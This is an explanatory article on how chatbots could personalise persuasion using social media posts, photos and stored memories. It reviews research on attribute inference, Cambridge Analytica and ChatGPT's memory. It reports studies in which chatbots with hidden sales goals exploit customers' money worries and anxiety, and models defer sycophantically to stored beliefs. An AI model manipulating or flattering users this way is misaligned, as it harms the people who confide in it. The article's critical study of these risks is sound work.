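# Personalised persuasion by chatbots that use social media posts, photos and past conversations: how it works and how it can be limited

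## What personalised persuasion by a chatbot is

Personalised persuasion is trying to change what someone believes or does with a message fitted to that person. Salespeople, doctors and friends have always done this, and chatbots now can too. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told an employer's AI platform about bad sleep, burnout and the financial strain of a recent divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate calculated by licensed software. When the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them, it could use these disclosures to argue either way, since exhaustion is a reason to refuse and financial strain is a reason to accept. Lachman asks who the chatbot is working for at that moment. The case is a thought experiment, but every part of it relies on ordinary technology.

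Personalised persuasion has four steps. First, the system gathers data, here from the nurse's earlier chats, though it could also use social media posts and photos. Second, it infers a user profile, a description of the person that may include things they never stated, such as that the nurse is close to resigning. Third, it chooses arguments and a tone to fit the profile. Fourth, it learns from the reply. If the nurse answers that money is not really the worry, the next message can leave out the bills and mention the colleagues who will have to cover the ward. The reply also adds to the data, so the process repeats.

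Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, sort the research in a similar way, by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalisation, and how the message reaches its reader. They argue that generative AI eases the "identification-customization" challenge. A persuader has to find out what moves someone and then write a message to suit, and both used to cost too much to do for one person at a time.

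Such a chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, using patterns from a vast body of training text. The text someone gives the model is called the prompt. The context window is all the text the model can draw on for one reply, including earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The newest models from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, have room for a million tokens (word fragments), which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Someone can therefore personalise a model by placing the nurse's history in its context window, without retraining it.

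### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Whether the nurse's chatbot does anything wrong depends first on how it persuades. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It can bypass reasoning, so that the person never notices the influence. It can also overpower reasoning, as when someone recognises a surge of guilt but gives in to it anyway. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.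 Coercion is not persuasion, because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, restates these definitions before testing a Google model on 10,101 people. It usefully adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. It also describes manipulation as *deliberately* getting round someone's capacity to reason. The earlier wording seems better suited to chatbots, because El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by how they are likely to work on the reader, regardless of intent. A model may have picked up guilt-inducing phrases from its training without anyone at the hospital or the software company wanting them, and these phrases impair the nurse's judgement just as much as intended ones would.

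Both papers separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's ability to think a decision through, whatever happens next. Outcome harm means the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other, as four versions of the nurse's story show.

| | The nurse ends up no worse off | The nurse ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | The chatbot weighs the pay against the bills and the burnout; the nurse takes one shift and copes. No harm. | The chatbot gives the same honest account, but neither party knows the ward is about to lose more staff, and the shift ends in collapse. Outcome harm only. |
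| **Manipulation** | The chatbot plays on the nurse's dread of debt; the nurse accepts, and the money happens to help. Process harm only. | The chatbot plays on the same dread, and the nurse accepts and relapses into burnout. Both harms. |

The chatbot uses the same things the user confided in all four versions. El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent process harm in personalisation, and they treat it as part of an honest adviser's job. Someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for a break that apply to people with that history. But personalisation also makes manipulation more effective, because a person prone to anxiety is easier to frighten. A ban on using personal facts would therefore block good advice as well as manipulation.

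El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that this line is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach, in their example, cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. True statements can also be used to persuade harmfully, since they list cherry-picking among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion. A chatbot that gave the nurse correct figures about the bills but left out the burnout would be steering the decision without saying anything false.

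### From Facebook Likes to Cambridge Analytica

Psychological targeting is older than chatbots. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, along with their profile details and the results of surveys and personality tests. The study compressed a table of users against 55,814 Likes into 100 summary components, then fitted regressions to predict each trait from those components. Given a random pair of one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For a gay and a heterosexual man, the figure was 88%, though sorting such a pair is much easier than picking out the roughly 4% of men in the sample who counted as gay. Fewer than 5% of the users in the gay group had links to explicitly gay pages, so the predictions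 relied mostly on less obvious clues.

Personality was harder to predict. Predicted openness to experience correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they take the questionnaire twice. For satisfaction with life, the correlation was only 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their consent and without their noticing.

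*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether matching advertisements to people's personality traits makes them more persuasive, using three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people whose Likes tend to go with a trait, such as "Stargate" with introversion. In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, women who saw an advertisement matched to their level of extraversion were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. There were about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached with matched advertisements and 10 with mismatched ones, and matching had no effect on clicks. The comparison also overstates the benefit of matching, because the mismatched advertisement was written for the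 opposite temperament. In a campaign for a puzzle game, a tailored text led to about 15% more installs than the company's standard text.

By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British SCL group, had made the idea notorious. It acquired personality profiles of about 30 million Americans from the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan, whose app had collected data from its users and their Facebook friends. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company's supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. Choosing or writing messages for narrow groups using data about them, as the company did, is called microtargeting. As *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts, a British parliamentary committee judged that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices contributed to a "democratic crisis".

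The company's actual abilities seem to have been more modest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, examined seized servers, emails and code and found mostly standard methods from freely available software. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Staff had doubts about what the leadership was telling the public. The ICO also found no involvement in the Brexit campaign beyond some initial enquiries, although the company's supposed role there still appears in the academic literature.

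In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (Hersh, 2018), the political scientist told the US Senate why Cambridge Analytica's persuasion probably failed. Campaign models that predict whether a voter is black or Hispanic are wrong 25–30% of the time, and personality is much harder to predict. Voters also punish candidates for messages clearly meant for someone else, which often cancels the gains. Persuasive effects fade quickly, and because the ballot is secret, campaigns rarely find out whom they persuaded and so cannot improve much between elections. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), Kogan told senators there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign, though he had every reason to play it down. Hersh stressed how uncertain he was. To his knowledge, neither Cambridge Analytica nor Facebook had published an experiment that could settle the question, so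 the company's claims lack evidence, but this does not prove that the method cannot work.

### What a chatbot changes

Several of Hersh's objections are weaker when a chatbot does the persuading. A campaign had to guess at neuroticism from Likes, whereas the nurse has described the burnout outright. A badly aimed advertisement loses votes, but a chatbot whose argument is badly aimed can correct it in the next message, after the user objects. The chatbot also gets an answer within seconds, although a nurse who agrees in a chat may still not turn up for the shift. However, a chatbot's effects will not necessarily last longer than an advertisement's.

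Matz and colleagues used ten advertisements for three million women, whereas a language model can now write a separate text for each of them at little cost. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny calls this the "industrialization of influence". But he thinks an online world shaped around each user has not yet arrived, and that for now AI helps more with targeting advertisements than with personalising messages. Lachman is less cautious and calls such content 65 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives and four times as effective as political advertising, though these figures mean little without details of the experiments behind them.

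A conversation with a chatbot is also interactive and can last a long time. El-Sayed and colleagues include both among their reasons for treating generative AI as a new kind of risk. A system can adjust a manipulative strategy to each message the user types, and over a long exchange it can shift the user's view in steps too small to notice. The chatbot could manipulate the nurse this way without sending any single message that looked like pressure.

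People tell chatbots things that no data broker could have sold to Cambridge Analytica. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots in mental health, often described sharing what they would not tell another person, because the chatbot seemed private and did not judge them. In the ChatGPT histories behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), more than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, as did 51% of those about health. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, above their emails and social media posts. They were also unwilling to hand over their emails or search history in return for a better chatbot. People confide in chatbots to get help with a problem, which is hard to read as permission to build a profile for persuasion.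 A chatbot could also ask for missing details, as Teeny notes, and the user would see the question as interest.

The last change is that there is no public copy of the message. Journalists and rival candidates can catch a false claim in a television advertisement because they see the same advertisement as everyone else. If a hospital's chatbot gave each tired nurse a different reason to accept the low rate, the nurses would find out only by comparing their screens. Private records do exist, so Lachman overstates the point in describing these conversations as private, unmonitored and never audited. The companies that run chatbots keep more detailed and lasting records than their users can see, according to *Engagement-Optimized Care*, and courts can subpoena those records.

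## What posts and photos reveal about a person

Lachman's nurse told the chatbot about the divorce and the burnout. If the nurse had said nothing, a system with access to the nurse's social media could still have tried to guess both. Attribute inference means deducing facts a person has not stated, such as income or health, from text or images. Its accuracy depends heavily on which fact is being inferred. In recent tests, models nearly always recognised someone's sex from a few photos but were often no better than chance at inferring income.

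### From a post to a guess

Suppose the nurse posts a complaint about the first bus after a night shift, a joke about the week before payday, and a photo of dinner with one plate on the table. None of these posts mentions an employer, a bank balance or a marriage. But a language model's training text contains many such details alongside people's jobs, incomes and households, so the model can guess that the nurse works in a hospital, is short of money and lives alone. The last guess could easily be wrong, since a partner may have been at work.

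Single clues are weak, so inference systems combine them. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SopriBench, a synthetic test set of 50 invented users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, containing 781 planted private facts. Only 8% of these facts appear outright in a post, while 63% can be inferred only by combining several posts. For example, a scrap of map in a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a station on the way home are each harmless alone, but together they can narrow down where someone lives. The paper's own system, Argus, keeps a list of hypotheses about the user, each linked to the posts that support it. It checks uncertain hypotheses with tools such as web and map search, and includes only well-supported ones in the final profile.

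To score the guesses, researchers need to know the correct answers. Some get them by asking real people to fill in a questionnaire. Others, including Peng and colleagues, invent the users, which makes the answers certain and exposes nobody. But one model then reads clues that another model wrote, and real posts are probably messier. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that earlier tests of personality inference relied largely on synthetic data or crowdsourced labels.

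Human annotators are an unreliable standard for some attributes. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, had people judge which of 22 attributes they could infer from each of 65 images. The judges agreed more than 90% of the time on objective matters such as medical or financial information, but only 55–68% of the time on ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. A model's accuracy at detecting someone's emotional state from a photo means little if people can barely agree on whether the photo reveals it.

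Results also depend on the scoring rule. When Peng and colleagues removed the step in which Argus verifies its evidence, the share of planted facts it matched rose from 71% to 74%, but a score that gives more credit for precise and sensitive guesses fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Without that step, Argus made more guesses that were right but vague, such as naming the city but not the building.

### Personality and demographics from text

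Kosinski and colleagues had to fit their regressions on Facebook Likes to a sample of people whose traits were already known, but language models don't need such a sample. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that these models can deduce private attributes from indirect cues in a text, rather than recalling them from training data.

The method now works well on test sets built for it. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that got 86.7% of its guesses right on SynthPAI, a synthetic set covering eight attributes, and 84.6% on PANDORA, which contains comments by real Reddit users. For more than 98% of its guesses, the system cited supporting posts. Deleting the cited posts reduced its success much more than deleting the same number of random ones, so the citations did identify posts that mattered to the guesses. A privacy tool could use such citations to rewrite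 only the few posts that reveal something.

Personality is harder to predict. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts and asked the models to score each person on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits. These scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at 0.29 to 0.33. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means the model places someone on the correct side of the average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models predicted openness and extraversion best, but Kosinski and colleagues had already predicted openness more accurately using Likes alone, with a correlation of 0.43. A later study found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, and the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

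Conversation may reveal more than posts do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, report correlations of up to 0.44 when GPT-4 interviewed people, which would put about 65% of them on the correct side of the average. Although the survey concludes that language models cannot yet replace validated tests where the stakes are high, advertisers and campaigns can use much less accurate estimates.

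### Models that look a person up

Models with web access can now read a person's posts without someone collecting them first. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave such models only the X usernames of 1,384 people who had stated their age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both identified gender correctly for almost four in five accounts. o3 was better at identifying age group (90% correct, against 72% for GPT-4o), while GPT-4o was better at identifying class (88% against 65%) and political camp (59% against 42%).

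The high figures for age and class are less impressive given how broad the categories were. "Adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the researchers merged the lower middle, middle and upper middle classes into one group. A program that always answered "adult, middle class" would probably have scored well too, but Alizadeh and colleagues compare their results only with random guessing. o3's score for class also ranged from 18% to 65% across three wordings of the question. The survey was seven years old, so some people may have changed class or politics since.

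The researchers also set up 48 synthetic accounts, of which X suspended 21. A suspended account shows only a name and a profile picture, yet the models guessed gender and politics about as accurately for these accounts as for the live ones. This suggests that some of the guesses came from stereotypes about names and faces rather than from posts, but the evidence is weak because there were so few accounts.

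None of the browsing models that could reach the profiles refused the task. A persuader could therefore have started a user profile without a data broker or even a copy of the posts.

### What photos and videos add

Photos help models infer personal details most when those details are visible. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRISM, a synthetic set of more than 500 user profiles with posts and generated images. Six models tried to infer 12 attributes, first from text alone and then with the images, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 18.5 to 92.9 for sex and from 7.2 to 44.0 for age. The increase for sex exaggerates what the images revealed. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 18.5 probably means that the models often gave no answer when they had only text.

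Images barely changed the scores for relationship status and slightly lowered those for location and hobbies, which people tend to write about anyway. Every model scored below 6 on income. Twenty graduate students who studied some of the profiles scored zero on income, so the posts may have contained no usable clue. The students averaged 37 across all 12 attributes, compared with 54 for the best model, Google's Gemini, and took more than twice as long.

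SopriBench reports a similar contribution from images. A method that read only text recovered 34% of the planted facts, and one that also looked at the images recovered 49%. Agents that could search the web and consult maps recovered 63–71%, so looking things up added about as much as the images, or more.

Another test, *MultiPriv* (2026), measures whether a model can tell that separate pictures belong to the same person and link, say, a face to a place and then to a name. Sun, Li and colleagues created 40 synthetic people for it, each with ten linked images. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, scored 0.87 out of 1, and GPT-5 scored 0.46. GPT-5's low score reflects its safety training more than a lack of ability, because it refused 45% of the tasks and was right on 91% of those it answered. Qwen3-VL refused only about 1%, so a persuader who meets a refusal from one model can switch to another.

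The video test is the closest of these to everyday life because its material is real. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They call the models' abilities superhuman, but their accuracy figures cover only the videos for which a model gave an answer. For example, Qwen2.5-VL was right about marital status in 88% of the videos for which it answered, but it declined to answer for nine videos in ten. Counting unanswered videos as wrong allows a fairer comparison with the study's 60 human volunteers, who could also answer "unknown" but did so only for location.

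| Attribute | PRISM, text only | PRISM, with images | Videos, when the model answered | Videos, all | Volunteers, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 19 | 93 | 79% | 59% | 67% |
| Age | 7 | 44 | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Occupation | 59 | 72 | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Location | 50 | 48 | 37% | 28% | 21% |
| Education | 7 | 14 | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Relationship or marital status | 22 | 23 | 67% | 24% | 48% |
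| Health | 35 | 43 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Income | 1 | 2 | 18% | 14% | 23% |

The PRISM scores are averages over six models, and the video percentages are for Qwen-VL-Max, the study's default model. By this measure, no model in the video study beat the volunteers on gender, age or marital status, and none led by more than seven points on anything else. Random guessing among the six income bands would have scored about 17%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

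The video study also shows that the clues can be weak. One model took slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water as a sign that a woman was filming, and inferred that she was single because nobody else appeared. The models' explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers blurred objects that a model had cited as evidence and ran the test again, they found that some of the most frequently cited objects, such as mobile phones, had been making the guesses worse.

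### Traits, circumstances and vulnerabilities

"Anxious", "recently divorced" and "likely to accept harmful extra shifts when made to feel guilty" are three different kinds of claim about the nurse. Anxiety is a lasting trait, and the divorce is a current circumstance. The claim about shifts describes a vulnerability, a likelihood of acting against one's own interest in response to a particular appeal. Because a vulnerability depends on the appeal as well as the person, the same nurse might give in to guilt about colleagues but ignore a warning about debt.

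The benchmarks above mostly test traits and circumstances. None of them labels people by the appeals they would give in to, and nobody could determine such labels from a timeline. To find them, a researcher would have to make the appeal to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare how many in each group acted against their own interest. Even that would show only a difference between groups, not the appeal's effect on the nurse, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the appeal. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed characteristic of the user. Compliance in the study varied with whether a message invoked authority, urgency or other people's behaviour, even when the task was much the same.

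In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave customer service chatbots instructions, hidden from the customer, to push an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. They compared the replies to pairs of customers whose messages differed in one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. With the sales goal in place, nine open models became more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for comfortable ones, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models did not single out customers who had nobody to talk to, and they exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones.

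So models already treat some circumstances as opportunities to persuade. But the customers in this experiment were invented and stated their weak points outright, so the experiment does not show that a model could have inferred those weak points or that a real customer would have given in.

Models are weak at detecting recent changes in someone's life, which a persuader looking for such openings would want to know about. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recover the interests of real social media users from up to two years of posts. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false interests, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.39 for lasting interests and 0.12 for recent ones. Models also tended to reduce several specific interests to one or two broad categories. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), which covers more than 7,000 real users of Chinese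 platforms, likewise found that 14 models held on to old traits and handled fading interests poorly. A divorce may leave more obvious traces than a change in hobbies, though many people never post about their divorce.

### Most of the people flagged may not be vulnerable

Suppose someone nevertheless built a detector for one vulnerability, such as the nurse's supposed weakness for guilt. No study has measured such a detector, so the figures here are invented. The vulnerability affects 5% of users. The detector flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 10,000 users, it flags 400 of the 500 who are vulnerable and 950 of the 9,500 who are not. Only 400 of the 1,350 people flagged, or about 30%, are vulnerable.

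Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. With V for "vulnerable" and F for "flagged":

$$P(V \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(F \mid V)\,P(V) + P(F \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

The share of flagged users who are actually vulnerable depends heavily on how common the vulnerability is. It would be two-thirds if 20% of users had the vulnerability, but only 7% if 1% had it. At the original rate of 5%, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

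A mass persuader can use such a test, even though a doctor would hardly treat patients on the basis of it alone. Vulnerable people are six times as common in the flagged group as among users in general, and the persuader reaches 80% of vulnerable people by contacting 13.5% of users. The test's value depends on how much the persuader loses when a message goes to the wrong person. If a guilt appeal always works on vulnerable people and always annoys everyone else, sending it to all users is worthwhile only when the gain from each vulnerable person is more than 19 times the loss from each annoyed one. Sending it only to flagged users is worthwhile once the gain is about 2.4 times the loss. If the persuader loses nothing by annoying people, it needs no detector and can try the appeal on everyone.

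A chatbot can also improve on the first guess by asking the person a question. If the answer were as informative as the detector and independent of it, 77% of the people flagged by both would be vulnerable. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the answer would partly repeat what the posts had already revealed.

The 950 people flagged by mistake receive the guilt appeal too. Many will ignore it, but it may cloud the judgement even of some who turn the shift down, which El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm. They can't correct a label they never see, and if the chatbot saves it, it can distort the advice they get for months. Such errors also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates, and a model that treats the absence of other people in a video as a sign of being single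 will mislabel people with partners who like to film alone.

The same detector would cause harm even if a hospital used it to protect its staff. If the hospital did not offer extra shifts to anyone flagged, it would deny 950 people work they could have handled and still offer the shifts to 100 people who needed protecting.

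## What a chatbot keeps from past conversations

A chatbot may have a written record of the nurse's fears, because the nurse typed them out last month while asking for help, whereas a persuader who works from posts and photos has to guess at them. Chatbot memory is information from earlier conversations that a system saves and supplies to the model in later ones. Chatting does not change the model, so when the nurse opens a new conversation, the model has no information from the old one unless other software puts it into the context window.

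### From a passing remark to a stored note

Suppose the nurse asks for help with a job application and mentions being afraid of failing in a new job. While replying, the model writes a short note, such as "User is afraid of failing after a change of job", and passes it to a program that saves it under the nurse's account. The nurse doesn't have to ask for this, because the model has been instructed to save anything that might be useful later.

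Three weeks later, the nurse opens a new chat and asks whether to take an extra shift on Saturday. The software adds the note to the system prompt, the instructions and background text that come before the user's first message. The model processes the note and the question together. Its reply may mention the fear, be shaped by it without mentioning it, or be unaffected by it.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version of this as

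$$p = [\,M_u \parallel q\,]$$

where $M_u$ is the full set of notes about user $u$, $q$ is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two into one prompt, $p$. In this design every note accompanies every question, so the dread of failure is in the context window even when the nurse wants a soup recipe. Prompts that people have extracted from commercial assistants suggest that this is how they usually work.

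The alternative is to search the notes and supply only those that seem relevant. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The software then selects the notes whose numbers are close enough to those of the question. Such a search would probably find the nurse's note when the question is about the Saturday shift, but not when it is about the soup.

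With either method, the note leaves out the circumstances of the original remark. The nurse may have been joking, or writing after a terrible week, but the model that answers the question about Saturday is given only a statement of fact.

### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version kept a list of separate notes, which it wrote during conversations, mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". These notes went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many past chats to work out what to remember. A more capable version, released in June 2026, continually revises a broader summary of the user. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

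This kind of revision matters to anyone trying to persuade the nurse, because an appeal based on a divorce that ended a year ago is likely to fail. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in OpenAI's own tests, which still leaves about a quarter of the time-sensitive answers wrong. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.

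Depending on the plan and country, the summary can draw on past conversations, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT searches these sources only when context seems likely to improve the answer. It can also use remembered details to word a web search, so two nurses who type the same question may get answers based on different pages.

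OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show how quickly this has changed:

| Date in 2026 | Change to ChatGPT's memory |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Paying users can get specific details from old chats more reliably, with links to the chats used |
| 5 May | Replies draw more on past chats, files and Gmail for paying users; a "Sources" button shows what personalised a reply |
| 4 June | The automatically updated summary begins to replace the list of notes |
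| 12 June | Users can delete the remembered information in the summary and turn memory off in one step |
| 14 August | Users can seal off an existing project, so that its chats and outside chats no longer inform each other |
| 27 August | Temporary chats can use existing memories if the user chooses, but do not create new ones |

Since February, OpenAI has also used chats and memories to choose advertisements for some users who have ad personalisation switched on.

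Users can see only part of their profile. OpenAI says the summary may omit details and the list of sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a note made from it. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available, and some want to. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects that the change disrupted the explicit list's role as a "lightweight configuration layer".

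Anthropic's Claude also has memory, which is on by default for personal accounts. The version that reached all users in March 2026 extracted details after each chat and kept them as a running summary, according to a Syracuse University guide. Anthropic has since moved users to a new system, which mythos.one, a personal website, describes as a set of separate entries that Claude updates during the chat. If so, this is the opposite of ChatGPT's change from separate entries to a summary.

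According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, and it saves other sensitive topics only if the user turns on a setting that allows it. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so it may still be able to find a fact that is missing from memory.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

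*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually kept, whereas company documents describe what a memory system should keep. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, who requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them to the study. Data from 65 of them contained saved memories, 2,050 in all.

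The researchers traced each entry to the message that triggered it and searched that message for wording such as "remember" or "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. A keyword search can miss unusually worded requests, but it would have to miss more than 900 for requests to account for half of the entries. One OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, still describes saved memories as details that users "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". According to the company's main article on memory, ChatGPT may also save useful context on its own.

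Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the entries and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them. This was most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. Another finding was that 7% of entries contained data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, mostly about health. Of the participants, 35% had health information in memory.

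OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. But about 140 of the 2,050 saved entries (7%) were labelled sensitive, and the study detected only 84 requests to save anything. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved nearly 60 sensitive entries unasked. The labels are imperfect, though. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o's labels only 74% of the time.

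GPT-4o also found psychological information, meaning statements about what the user wants, feels, believes or intends, in 52% of entries. It agreed with the human annotators on this category 93% of the time. One entry records that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Another records loneliness despite friends and family. A third records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money is short and doctors are hard to reach. A persuader could infer from this that the user trusts the chatbot and has few other sources of help.

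Most of the psychological entries were probably less sensitive than these, since 73% of them recorded ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to save lasting goals rather than passing feelings, which fits OpenAI's stated policy of leaving out short-lived details.

A saved note that a user fears failure gives a persuader a specific fear to appeal to, in words close to the user's own. The note does not show which appeals would persuade that user.

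Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said, but they measured word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's full history. Some of this overlap is bound to be chance, because a long history contains most common words. The figure falls to 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it.

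GPT-4o's judgement of whether each entry followed from the history is a better guide. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9%, or about three entries per person, as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the entries in this last group probably rested on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, while others went beyond what the user had said. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

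These checks compare the entry only with the chat, so they can miss errors about the person. If the nurse wrote to ChatGPT on behalf of an anxious friend and did not say so, a note that the nurse was anxious would count as well grounded.

The participants were mostly young men from Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 conversations, so lighter users may have less in memory. The system has also changed. Dash and colleagues counted only saved notes, which they could trace to single messages. No single message triggers a summary that ChatGPT composes from many chats, so the 96% figure has no direct equivalent in the new system. But OpenAI promotes dreaming partly because it picks up context without explicit requests, so there is little reason to expect that users now start more of the saving. Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords questions so that they reveal less.

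### When a stored fact turns up in the wrong conversation

*PersistBench* tests how models handle notes that should not affect the answer. In 200 of its cases, a model may bring a fact from one part of the user's life into an answer about another, as when the nurse asks for a soup recipe and gets a remark about the divorce. Another 200 test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In these cases, the notes record a belief or an identity, and the question calls for a neutral answer. For example, the notes might say that the nurse considers night work harmless, and the question might be what research has found about its effects on health. A further 100 cases require a stored fact for a good answer, which helps identify models that avoid mistakes by ignoring memory.

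Pulipaka and colleagues ran 18 models on these cases and used another model to grade the replies. The table gives failure rates for five of the 18.

| Model | Irrelevant fact intruded | Deferred to stored belief or identity | Missed a helpful fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
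| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 17% |

These rates come from a search procedure that kept altering the invented notes and questions to find combinations that made models fail, so they are not the rates to expect in everyday use. Each model also answered three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. If the three answers were independent, a failure rate of 53% would mean that about 22% of single answers were bad, and 98% would mean roughly 72%. The actual rates for single answers lie between these figures and the published ones, because a model that fails once on a case is likely to fail on it again. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

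The experiment shows that the notes caused many of the failures. When the researchers shuffled the notes among the cases, intrusions became 2 to 12 times rarer, depending on the model. The shuffled cases may also be closer to ordinary use, because nobody had searched for the worst pairing of notes and case. Turning memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. The failures persisted when the test question came at the end of a longer conversation.

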